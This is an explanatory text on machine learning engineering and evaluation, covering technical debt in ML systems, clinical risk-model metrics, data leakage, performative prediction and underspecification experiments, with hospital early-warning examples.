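A configuration is the set of choices that defines a particular model, such as which features it uses, which data it trains on and how the training program runs. Sculley and colleagues report that engineers and researchers often treat it as an afterthought, although a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of traditional code. They give these examples of what it may have to take into account:

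- Feature A has incorrect values from 14 to 17 September.
- Feature B is missing from data before 7 October.
- Feature C needs different code before and after 1 November, because the logging format changed.
- Feature D is unavailable in live use, so the live model needs two substitutes.
- Feature Z requires extra memory during training.
- Features Q and R cannot appear together, because of limits on response time.

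These facts interact. A team that trains on data from September to November has 91 days of data. If the model uses feature A, four of those days are unusable, which leaves 87. Adding feature B leaves only the 55 days from 7 October onward, and feature C needs different code for the first 25 of those days and the last 30. A developer who forgets about feature A may get no error message, since the training program can run normally on four days of wrong values. Forgetting about feature D is worse for evaluation, because the offline score will be for a model that nobody can run live.

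The paper recommends that developers write each configuration as a small change from an earlier one, use tools that show the difference between two models and check basic facts automatically, and put configurations through code review. If developers copy configurations instead, correcting a date in one copy leaves the others wrong. *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites work by Tang and colleagues, who found that duplication adds significantly to debt, particularly in configuration and model code.

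McAteer considers configuration debt the easiest kind to fix, mainly by keeping all the settings in one place. A new developer could then find the setting for feature B more easily, but would not learn that the feature's data begin on 7 October unless somebody had written that down or built a check for it.

### Thresholds that outlive their model

One setting deserves particular care. People often set alert thresholds by hand, and retraining can make the old value wrong.

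Suppose the model's scores are all too low, and the hospital sends an alert for any score above 25%. On a typical day, 50 patients score above 25% and another 30 score between 21% and 25%. Retraining corrects this by raising every score by a fifth. The model still ranks the patients in the same order, so its AUC does not change, but 80 patients now score above 25%, so the number of alerts rises by 60%.

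Sculley and colleagues suggest setting the threshold automatically from held-out data after each update, which also saves work when a company runs many models. People still have to specify what the threshold is meant to achieve. If the hospital chose 25% because staff can visit only 50 patients a day, the threshold should rise to 30%. If it chose 25% because any patient with a one-in-four risk deserves a visit, the threshold should stay at 25%. In that case, the extra 30 alerts are correct, and the old model was missing patients who needed attention.

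### Three things to monitor

The paper proposes three starting points for live monitoring. The simplest is to check for prediction bias, a difference between what a model predicts on average and what happens. If pᵢ is the predicted probability for patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if that patient deteriorates and 0 otherwise, a model without prediction bias should satisfy, apart from chance variation:

(1/N) × the sum of pᵢ = (1/N) × the sum of yᵢ.

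This check can detect the change to the lactate analyser described earlier. If the average true lactate is 2, the average true risk is 14%, but after the supplier's correction the model predicts 12%. Among 1,000 patients, it predicts 120 cases when about 140 occur. The observed count has a standard deviation of about 11 from chance, so a gap of 20 is suspicious but not conclusive. With 4,000 patients, the expected gap is 80 and the standard deviation is about 22, which is much clearer evidence of a change.

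A useless model can pass the check for prediction bias. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients deteriorate and a model gives every patient a risk of 5%. It predicts 50 cases and 50 occur, so it has no prediction bias. It is also perfectly calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, because 5% of the patients given a risk of 5% deteriorate. But it cannot distinguish patients who will deteriorate from those who won't, and with an alert threshold of 25% it will never send an alert. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and present the check as a diagnostic, not a comprehensive test.

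Checking each group separately helps. If 12 of the 50 cases occur among 600 patients on general wards and 38 among 400 on a cardiac ward, the constant model predicts 30 and 20, so it fails the check for both groups. A model that gives every patient the average for their ward would pass, but it could not distinguish between patients on the same ward. The check also works only if the model has not affected the outcomes. If staff respond to alerts and prevent 10 of 50 expected cases, accurate predictions will look too high.

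The paper's second proposal is an action limit, a cap on how often a system may do something such as place a bid or mark a message as spam. Reaching the limit should trigger an alert and an investigation. The limit also needs to be connected to the system it is supposed to control. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades but had not linked it to any automatic control, and the firm ended up with billions of dollars in unintended positions. A hospital that normally sees 50 alerts a day could set a limit of 150. Blocking further alerts might be dangerous during an epidemic, so it would be safer to call an engineer. The hospital also needs a minimum, because a cap does not catch a model that has stopped sending alerts.

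The remaining proposal is to monitor the systems that supply the data and pass their alerts on to the team that runs the model. For the lactate analyser this would be the quickest of the three checks, because the average reported value falls from 2.4 to 2.0 as soon as the update takes effect and the team does not have to wait to see which patients deteriorate. Breck and colleagues later found that several Google teams did no such monitoring, because they assumed that the team running the larger service that supplied their data would notice any problem. The researchers point out that the smaller team may depend on something in the data that the larger team does not check.

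### Can anyone measure the debt?

In place of the strict metric that the debt metaphor lacks, Sculley and colleagues offer five questions:

- How easily can the team test an entirely new algorithm at full scale?
- What are all the data dependencies, direct and indirect?
- How precisely can the team measure the effect of a change?
- Does improving one model or input make others worse?
- How quickly can new team members learn the system?

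The answers can guide a discussion, but they do not add up to a cost. Two years later Breck and colleagues, again at Google, turned the advice into a number. The 28 tests of their ML Test Score fall into four sections of seven: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and sharing the documented results, or a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals:

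score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring).

A team with 6 points for data, 5 for its model, 4 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring therefore scores 1. According to the rubric, a system at this level may have serious holes in reliability. Scores above 3 and up to 5 indicate testing strong enough for mission-critical systems, and scores above 5 are exceptional. Breck and colleagues write that adding any test will raise the score, but under their own formula this team could complete the seventh data test and still score 1.

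Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and published the average result for each test, but not the teams' final scores. Each test was in place at no more than 80% of the teams, though most tests earned at least some credit at half of them or more. One team discovered that an untested thousand-line file was creating its model's inputs. Another realised it had no way to tell if its worldwide service was giving poor predictions in a single country.

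Perhaps the most important test, which was also among the least common, checks for training/serving skew. This skew occurs when separate code calculates the same input for training and for live use, and the results differ. If the hospital's training code averages blood pressure over four hours and its live code averages it over one, the live model receives inputs unlike those it learned from. The offline score will not reflect this if the evaluation uses the training code. Breck and colleagues report that such errors had caused problems in live service for many teams.

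The rubric measures good practice, not debt. It does not estimate how many days of work a team would save by fixing something. The paper reports only that the scores broadly matched other impressions of Google's systems, and does not test whether teams with higher scores have fewer failures.

Google's researchers also tried to detect debt directly. In *Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt* (2023), they compared 117 measures of code and development work with engineers' own reports of three kinds of debt. No single measure explained even 1% of the variation in those reports. Models that combined the measures were usually right when they identified a problem, but they found only 10% to 25% of the problems that engineers reported. The researchers suggest that debt may depend on a comparison with something that does not exist yet. For example, code in an old programming language becomes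 a burden and needs replacing only when a better version becomes available, even though the code itself has not changed.

Measuring debt may still be possible. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026), which proposes a way to measure debt in AI agents, cites work by Ramasubbu and colleagues that linked specific liabilities in conventional software to repair costs and disruption. In the manifesto *Reframing Technical Debt*, a group of specialists, Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues (2025), are more cautious. They advise against a single metric for everyone and say that differences in context make projects difficult, if not impossible, to compare. They still recommend that teams fix problems that developers recognise but cannot quantify.

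### Is "debt" the right word?

Financial debt has a known principal and an agreed interest rate. *Strategic Technical Debt* (2026) observes that software researchers use these terms descriptively, as "metaphors, not models". It credits Schmid (2013) with a more formal treatment that includes the chance that the debt will ever cause extra work. In the earlier example, a redesign would take 15 days of work and save 120 days over five years. If the code has only a 10% chance of needing changes, the expected saving is 12 days and the redesign is no longer worthwhile.

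*A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) says that debt is a problem only if a team plans to change the affected system. This is less reassuring for machine learning, because a hospital that plans no changes might still have to repair its model after a supplier updates its laboratory's analyser.

Zachary Lipton raised a different objection in KDnuggets' *The High Cost of Maintaining Machine Learning Systems*, a commentary on the 2014 paper. He argued that debt usually implies a choice between a quick solution and a careful one, but many problems that machine learning can solve have no other solution. A hospital is not taking on debt in this sense by using a learned model if nobody can write the rules by hand. Lipton accepted that the debt metaphor fits glue code and dead experimental branches, where a team does choose speed over quality.

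De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue that "debt" wrongly implies that a debt-free state is achievable. In their view, feedback loops and data dependencies are permanent features of work on models that support decisions in institutions such as governments and health services.

But few people who use the metaphor believe in a debt-free state. Sculley and colleagues wrote, "Not all debt is bad, but all debt needs to be serviced", and Avgeriou and colleagues hold that all software contains some debt. The criticism is more convincing when applied to particular problems. A team can delete a dead branch or rebuild a pipeline and remove most of the cost. Watching for feedback or for changes in patients is a running cost for as long as the model is in use, more like rent than interest, so a budget for a single clean-up won't cover it.

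The term "technical debt" is also now used broadly. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 types of AI technical debt in 60 studies and discusses ethical debt and algorithmic bias under the same heading. Avgeriou and colleagues warn against such overuse and limit the term to internal qualities of software, mainly how easy it is to maintain and develop. By that definition, misjudging risk for one group of patients is a serious fault in a model, but it is not itself technical debt.

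### Have better tools solved the problem?

McAteer argues that newer tools have made part of the 2015 advice outdated. Teams can now use off-the-shelf software to keep versions of their data and trace which systems depend on it. But McAteer also says that platforms for managing pipelines can themselves become part of a pipeline jungle, and that the lack of standard building blocks for machine learning had become much worse by 2020.

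Teams do not always use the tools available to them. In *The Product Beyond the Model*, Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied 30 open-source products with machine learning components in depth and found that automated pipelines, model testing and monitoring were rare. Many of these projects resembled start-ups and had little visible involvement from data scientists, so a large company or hospital may do better. Breck and colleagues found that convenience mattered even at Google, where many teams tried a new model on a small share of live traffic before a full release, usually because their release software made this easy. One team without such software had tried it once, found it painful and said it would never do it again.

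## What an accuracy figure leaves out

A hospital could maintain its data pipelines, check its inputs every day and still be running a model that doesn't help its patients. Accuracy, the most familiar score on held-out data, is the share of predictions that are right. When the event being predicted is rare, a useless model can have very high accuracy.

### Ten thousand hospital stays

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 stays, and the patient deteriorated in 100 of them. A model that makes one prediction per stay and never sends an alert is right about the other 9,900, so its accuracy is 99%. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns of the same problem in screening for rare heart conditions.

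A second model does send alerts. It flags 80 of the 100 patients who deteriorated (true positives, or TP) and misses 20 (false negatives, FN). Among the 9,900 who did not deteriorate, it correctly leaves 8,910 alone (true negatives, TN) and raises 990 false alarms (false positives, FP). The standard measures all come from these four counts, with n as the total number of stays:

| Measure | Formula | Model with alerts | Model without alerts |
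|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | 89.9% | 99% |
| Sensitivity, or recall: share of events flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity: share of non-events left unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 100% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value: share of alerts that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 7.5% | undefined |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.14 | 0 |

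The model that finds 80 deteriorating patients is nine percentage points less accurate than the one that finds none, because accuracy counts a missed deterioration and a false alarm as equally bad. The model that finds 80 avoids 80 misses but raises 990 false alarms. The table also shows that a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity can have a precision of only 7.5%. Nurses would answer about 12 false alerts for each correct one.

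F1 is a common substitute for accuracy when events are rare. It leaves out true negatives, so it depends on which outcome the developers call positive. If they count "did not deteriorate" as positive, the same predictions have an F1 of 0.95 instead of 0.14. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 measures by two criteria. A measure met the first if correct probabilities give the best expected score, and the second if it either measures only statistical performance or properly weighs the consequences of different mistakes. F1 was the only measure that failed both.

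Accuracy fails the first criterion at most thresholds that doctors would use. Take 100 patients who each have a true risk of 20%, on a ward where staff treat anyone with a risk of 10% or more. A model that estimates the risk correctly flags all 100 and is right for about 20 of them, while a model that wrongly puts the risk at 5% flags nobody and is right for about 80.

Van Calster and colleagues found that correcting the probabilities from ADNEX, a model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, made it less accurate at a 10% threshold. In their study of 894 women, the original probabilities were too low on average. After the correction, more women with malignant tumours crossed the threshold, but so did more women with benign ones.

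### Ranking and calibration

Lowering a model's alert threshold raises its sensitivity and reduces its specificity. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every threshold. The area under it, the AUC, measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When a model has only two outputs, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the model that issues alerts has an AUC of 0.85 and the one that never does has 0.5.

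The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Random ranking gives an area under this curve (AUPRC) roughly equal to the prevalence, the share of cases with the event, which is 0.01 here. Some researchers prefer AUPRC for rare events because they think the AUC makes models look too good. Van Calster and colleagues don't find the AUC misleading as a measure of ranking, and they object that AUPRC changes with prevalence and doesn't directly account for true negatives. They agree that the AUC is an incomplete measure of a model, and that no AUC value is high enough to label a model useful.

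Both areas depend only on the order of the predictions, so dividing every prediction by ten would not change them. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a prostate cancer model altered in this way. A man with a 40% risk would be told that it is 4% and would decline a biopsy.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, which ranking metrics such as AUC do not measure. The weakest form requires only that there be no prediction bias. A stricter form requires predicted and observed frequencies to agree at each level of risk, and the strictest requires this for every combination of inputs, which Van Calster and colleagues consider practically unachievable. The ADNEX model had an AUC of 0.91, but 23% more women had malignant tumours than it predicted.

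The Brier score combines ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. It is hard to interpret for rare events because even a useless model can look excellent. A model that gives all 10,000 stays a risk of 1% scores 0.0099.

### When an alert is worth having

To decide whether to use a model, a hospital has to say how many false alarms it would accept to find one deteriorating patient. It can do this by setting a threshold probability p, the lowest risk at which staff should act. If p is 5%, staff are willing to check 20 patients to find one who is deteriorating, so they accept 19 false alarms for each true one. Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, uses this rate to subtract false alarms from true positives:

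net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

For the model with alerts, p = 5% gives:

80/10,000 − (990/10,000) × (1/19) = 0.0080 − 0.0052 = +0.0028.

This is equivalent to finding 28 deteriorating patients in 10,000 stays with no false alarms at all. Never alerting has a net benefit of zero, and alerting for every stay comes to −0.042, so the model is better than either. At p = 10% the hospital accepts only nine false alarms per true one:

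0.0080 − (990/10,000) × (1/9) = 0.0080 − 0.0110 = −0.0030.

Now the hospital would do better with no alerts. The result changes sign at p = 7.5%, the model's precision. If the model outputs probabilities, the developers could also raise its alert threshold and repeat the calculation with the new counts.

The right value of p depends on what staff do after an alert. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug to prevent heart attacks causes a side effect in 1% of patients, and the side effect is as bad as a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, a patient needs a risk of at least 10% for the benefit to match the harm. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, 5% is enough. If the hospital's 10,000 stays involved the same choice, its alerts would be worth having with the more effective drug but not with the weaker one, even though the model and its accuracy would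 be the same.

Some developers choose the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this implicitly sets p equal to the prevalence, so it still involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed patients, although it seems to avoid one. For the hospital, it would mean accepting 99 false alarms for each deteriorating patient found, possibly without anyone on the staff having agreed to that.

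Net benefit does not include the work of installing and running a model. Vickers and colleagues suggest subtracting an allowance for the burden of the test itself, or judging informally whether the gain is worth the effort. For a learned model, that effort includes years of maintenance, so a small hospital might not find a gain of 28 patients per 10,000 stays worthwhile.

### What a held-out score does establish

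If the 10,000 stays are independent and were not used to build or choose the model, its accuracy of 89.9% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The hospital can be fairly confident that the model would be right about 89% to 91% of the time on further stays from the same source. This rules out a model that has merely memorised its training examples. The estimate of sensitivity is much less certain because it rests on only 100 events. Its margin of error is about 8 points, so the true figure could plausibly be 72% or 88%.

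These figures describe live use only if the model's inputs are available when it makes the prediction, the recorded outcome is the one the hospital cares about, future patients resemble past ones, and acting on the predictions does not change the outcomes. If any of these assumptions is false, replacing accuracy with AUC or net benefit will not fix the problem, because the developers would calculate the new measure from the same records.

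### Information from after the prediction

Leakage occurs when developers train or test a model with information that it would not have in real use. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 hospital stays involve a deterioration, and that the stored records include a diagnosis code that staff enter after discharge. The code appears in 60 of those 100 stays and in no others, and a model learns to alert whenever the code is present. On held-out data, the model has 99.6% accuracy and 100% precision. In live use, the code is always blank when the model makes its prediction, so the model never sends an alert and is worthless, but its accuracy falls only to 99%.

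This mistake is common in research with MIMIC, a widely used archive of hospital records. According to *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), Ramadan and colleagues found that 37 of the 92 MIMIC studies they reviewed, all predicting outcomes of the current admission, used diagnosis codes finalised only after discharge. Some of these codes nearly reveal the outcome. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* gives the example of a code for brain death in a model that predicts death in hospital. MIMIC's documentation warns against using the codes this way.

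Leakage inflates a score less when the score is already high. *LeakBench* (2026) cites a hospital model whose AUPRC was 0.242 with inputs available at admission and 0.444 with leaked inputs. In *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), models without leakage were already 92.5% to 97.5% accurate. Adding the measurements that doctors use to define the disease raised accuracy to between 98.75% and 100%, because the models could reconstruct the diagnostic rule.

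Leakage can also be hard to notice. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) corrects an earlier version of its own model, which predicts death using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. An audit found that the inputs had included the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until discharge. A developer can also leak information while preparing data, for example by filling in missing blood results with an average that includes later measurements.

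*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. The total includes only errors that somebody had already found, so it does not measure how common leakage is. The paper also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Every study that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, failed to reproduce because of leakage, and a reader could not have spotted any of these errors from the papers alone.

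The standard remedy is to reconstruct what the record contained at the moment of prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) explains why a model can pass this check and still have little value. A doctor who is worried about a patient orders extra tests, and those orders enter the record before the results do. A model can legitimately use them, but it may then alert staff only after the doctor has recognised the problem. This matters especially for sequence models, because their input includes when staff acted and in what sequence.

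### The label and the goal

Developers need a recorded outcome, or label, for every training example, and often the label is only a substitute for what they want to predict. In the best-known case, an American algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Diagnosis codes have similar weaknesses. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, coders usually assign them after discharge for billing. The codes may leave out a condition, exaggerate it or record one that doctors only suspected, and an emergency patient's codes may cover only the complaint that brought the patient in.

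If the hospital's coders recorded only 60 of the 100 deteriorations, a model that predicted the codes perfectly would score perfectly on every measure while missing 40 patients. A model that correctly identified all 100 would appear to raise 40 false alarms, and its measured precision would be 60%. Developers who relied on the held-out scores would choose the worse model, and more data with the same labels would make them more confident in it. To discover the mistake, they would need doctors to review some of the patients' notes.

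The hospital's original label, death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, is better because it records events. But transfers also depend on free beds, and a patient rescued on the ward counts as never having deteriorated.

### Different patients

Distribution shift can make a model useless without reducing its accuracy. Suppose deterioration becomes half as common, occurring in 50 of 10,000 stays, and the model still has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It now finds 40 patients and raises 995 false alarms. Accuracy rises slightly, from 89.9% to 89.95%, but precision falls from 7.5% to 3.9%. At p = 5%, the net benefit falls from +0.0028 to −0.0012, so the hospital should switch the alerts off.

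This example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they often change too. If the new patients have milder symptoms, a smaller share of those who deteriorate may cross the alert threshold. The relation between inputs and outcome may also change, as it did when the supplier recalibrated the lactate analyser. Two models with the same held-out score may also respond differently to a shift, a problem called underspecification.

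Researchers can look for such problems with external validation, which means testing a model on patients from another place, period or setting. ADNEX's developers used data from 1999 to 2012, and the later study tested the model on women who joined between 2015 and 2019. The model still ranked them well but underestimated their risk, which the AUC alone would not have shown. Even a full external validation covers only the patients in it, and the hospital may later change in ways that the validation did not test.

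### Predictions that change the outcome

Drivers who hear a forecast that a road will be clear may crowd onto it and make the forecast wrong. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions made reliable economic forecasting impossible. In the 1950s, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon replied that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, and both stay within fixed limits, at least one forecast will match the outcome it produces.

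Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020, under the name performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, review the work that followed. In the usual theory, a model with parameters θ faces a fixed distribution of data. Here the distribution depends on the model, so it becomes D(θ), and the quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

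PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(θ; z) ], where ℓ is the loss and each case z comes from D(θ).

Since θ appears twice, developers can lower the performative risk in two ways. They can predict existing outcomes better, which is ordinary learning, or deploy a model that moves people towards outcomes that are easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

Suppose patients on a ward have a 30% risk of deterioration, and each percentage point of predicted risk prompts extra care that lowers the actual risk by half a point:

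actual risk (%) = 30 − 0.5 × predicted risk.

A model trained on old records predicts a 30% risk of deterioration, staff respond, and 15% of patients deteriorate. After retraining, it predicts 15%, staff relax, and 22.5% deteriorate. In the next round it predicts 22.5%, and 18.75% deteriorate. The swings shrink until the predicted and actual risk are both 20%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that once it is in use, no other model would do better on the resulting data.

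"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the data do not respond too strongly to the model. The exact condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data. In the ward example, retraining settles because a one-point change in the prediction changes the outcome by only half a point. If it changed the outcome by more than one point, the swings would grow with each retraining.

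*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can have a very high performative risk, so retraining until the predictions come true is not enough. On the ward, patients also do worse when the prediction is accurate. At the stable point the prediction is exactly right and 20% of patients deteriorate, but only 15% did when the model wrongly predicted 30%. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that accuracy "can be a paradoxical notion" when predictions determine what people do.

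### Harm that raises the score

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true and harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that wants to reduce unnecessary radiotherapy. The centre, which has always treated everyone, builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. It then treats only patients with a good prognosis, meaning those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

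The effect on the scores is easy to work out with invented numbers. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Radiotherapy makes no difference to those with slow-growing tumours, 70 of whom survive for six months. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive with treatment and 30 without it. The model predicts survival for the slow-growing group and death for the other:

| | Before the model | After the model |
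|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die, and both scores improve. Withholding treatment has made the two groups more different, which makes survival easier to predict.

A model that helps patients can also score worse after deployment. Suppose 50 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would deteriorate without treatment. Staff use a model to identify and treat the high-risk group, and only 20 patients in that group deteriorate. Using the model has prevented 30 deteriorations, but its AUC falls from 0.74 to 0.60. A hospital that saw only the lower AUC might withdraw the model.

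Calibration also doesn't show whether a model helps or harms patients. The cancer model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival, but only 30% survived, so a calibration check would reveal an error. It would also reveal one in the beneficial model, which predicted that 50% of high-risk patients would deteriorate when only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it to choose treatments has made no difference to outcomes. This applies only to models that guide treatment. A forecast used to plan staff rotas can stay calibrated and be very useful.

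The proofs assume that the model uses one yes-or-no input, that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated cases to future work. In their simulations, though, the AUC of harmful models rose after deployment even without extreme treatment effects, sometimes by more than 0.1. The proofs show that good scores after deployment can coincide with harm, but not how often they do.

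Doctors ration some treatments by prognosis. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may get worse. Better ECMO technology might later make the treatment worthwhile for them, but the hospital would have no new cases to learn this from.

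Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mainly on predictive performance, and measuring that cannot detect this kind of harm. Comparing patients' outcomes before and after deployment is more relevant, but other changes at the hospital can distort the comparison. They recommend a cluster randomised trial that randomly assigns which caregivers can see the model's predictions, then compares the two groups' patient outcomes. For choosing treatments, they also suggest a different kind of model that predicts what would happen to a patient with and without the treatment. Training such a model requires either data from large randomised trials or records that include every factor affecting both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

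## Experiments in which equal test scores hide different behaviour

A neural network's parameters usually start at random values, and the training program works through the examples in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so running the same program on the same records with a new seed produces a slightly different model. The two models normally have almost the same held-out score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues retrained models with new seeds to test whether the resulting models are interchangeable.

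### What the held-out score leaves open

The models that a team could reasonably have ended up with form a set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it with a reference model f₀ that performs well enough and a tolerance ε:

near-equal set = { f : error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε }, with both errors measured on the same test data.

A Rashomon set contains every model whose error exceeds a reference model's by no more than a chosen tolerance. If the reference model has an error of 8% and the tolerance is half a percentage point, the set includes every model with an error of up to 8.5%. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

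A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes a gap between what developers want from a model and what their procedure enforces. The procedure enforces accuracy on data like the training data, but developers may also want the model to ignore the time of day or to work with a new camera. If models with and without such a property score equally well, which kind the developers get can depend on chance.

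D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. At the start, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days they stay infectious. The rate is 0.2 when β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also when β is 0.45 and D is 4. Both versions fit the first weeks of case counts, and testing them on held-out counts from those weeks would not distinguish them. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infected in the first version and 12% in the second.

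### Retrain, compare, then stress-test

In these experiments, researchers train a model many times, changing only the random seed or one small component, and confirm that the resulting models score nearly the same on held-out data. They then run a stress test, which might compare accuracy across groups of people, use data from a new source, or change one detail of an input to see if the prediction changes. If the models differ much more on the stress test than on the held-out data, the training procedure does not determine how a model will behave under the stress test's conditions.

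D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. The models were 75.9% accurate on ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation across models of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, 95% of the models fall within a band 0.4 points wide on clean images and nearly 10 points wide on pixelated ones. The choice of test images can't explain the spread on pixelated images, because with 50,000 photographs it would produce a standard deviation of about 0.2 points at most.

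A model that performed well on images with one kind of damage did not necessarily perform well on images with another, so picking the model that did best on blurred photographs would not solve the problem. Larger models first trained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern. D'Amour and Heller report the same for two medical tasks. The seed affected how well models read retinal photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. It also affected how accurately models identified skin conditions in people with different skin types, while overall accuracy stayed stable. Laypeople had estimated the skin types from photographs, so some of those labels may be wrong.

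For language, the researchers used BERT, a Google model that learns from general text and is then trained further, or fine-tuned, for a particular task. They trained it from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often get this right by checking whether the sentences share words, but that shortcut fails on a pair such as "The nurse called the doctor" and "The doctor called the nurse". The models' rankings by standard accuracy and by stress-test accuracy were mostly only weakly correlated, so picking the model with the best standard score would have done little to ensure a good stress-test result.

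### Fifteen networks that predict kidney injury

The experiment closest to the hospital's early-warning model used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The task was to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors usually recognise from a rising level of creatinine in the blood. The models were recurrent neural networks, which process a record one step at a time. At step t, the network combines the new entries xₜ with hₜ₋₁, its summary of everything before them, and calculates the risk from the updated summary:

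hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), and riskₜ = s(hₜ).

Training determines the parameters of g and s. Each time step covered six hours, and the networks predicted whether kidney injury would occur within the next 48 hours.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks, using five seeds for each of three designs of g. They scored each network by the area under the precision-recall curve, normalised for how common the injury is. On held-out data the scores ran from 34.59 to 36.61 out of 100. These networks were less closely matched than the image models, and some of the two-point difference may come from their designs rather than the seed.

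A hospital record contains physiological information, such as the creatinine level, and operational information, such as the hour of a blood sample or the tests a doctor ordered. Operational information can help a prediction, because a blood sample taken at eleven at night may mean that a doctor is worried. But a network that relies on the hour could predict badly after the hospital reorganises its rounds, and testing on held-out data from before the change cannot detect this.

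The researchers therefore altered the test records. First they shifted only the time of day. Then they also removed laboratory tests, to imitate a hospital where doctors order different ones. Neither change affects whether the patient went on to develop kidney injury. A network that relied only on physiology would have made the same predictions after the time shift. Removing the tests is harder to interpret, because it removes both the results and the record that a doctor ordered them.

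The spread in scores changed less than the image results might suggest. Within a given time of day, the spread among networks was about 1.2 points on the original records, 1.5 after the clock shift and 1.8 after both changes. Over the whole test set, the networks' scores covered a wider range on the original records than on the altered ones. Judged by these scores, the experiment is weak evidence that the seed matters more in stress tests.

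The individual decisions are stronger evidence. D'Amour and colleagues took two networks that differed only in their seed and looked for patient-times (one patient at one six-hour step) at which altering the record flipped the decision between "at risk" and "not at risk". Both networks had flips in both directions, but mostly at different patient-times. If each network lost 100 alerts when the records changed, but only 20 at the same patient-times, they could look equally robust on an average score. Yet at 160 patient-times, one network would still send an alert and the other no longer would, and only the seed would determine which. Some of the flips in the study probably occurred in patients who were already close to the alert threshold, where a small change in risk is enough.

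Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues, in *Analyzing the role of model uncertainty for electronic health records*, found a similar pattern in recurrent networks. Population-wide measures, including AUC and calibration error, did not show how much predictions for individual patients varied between models.

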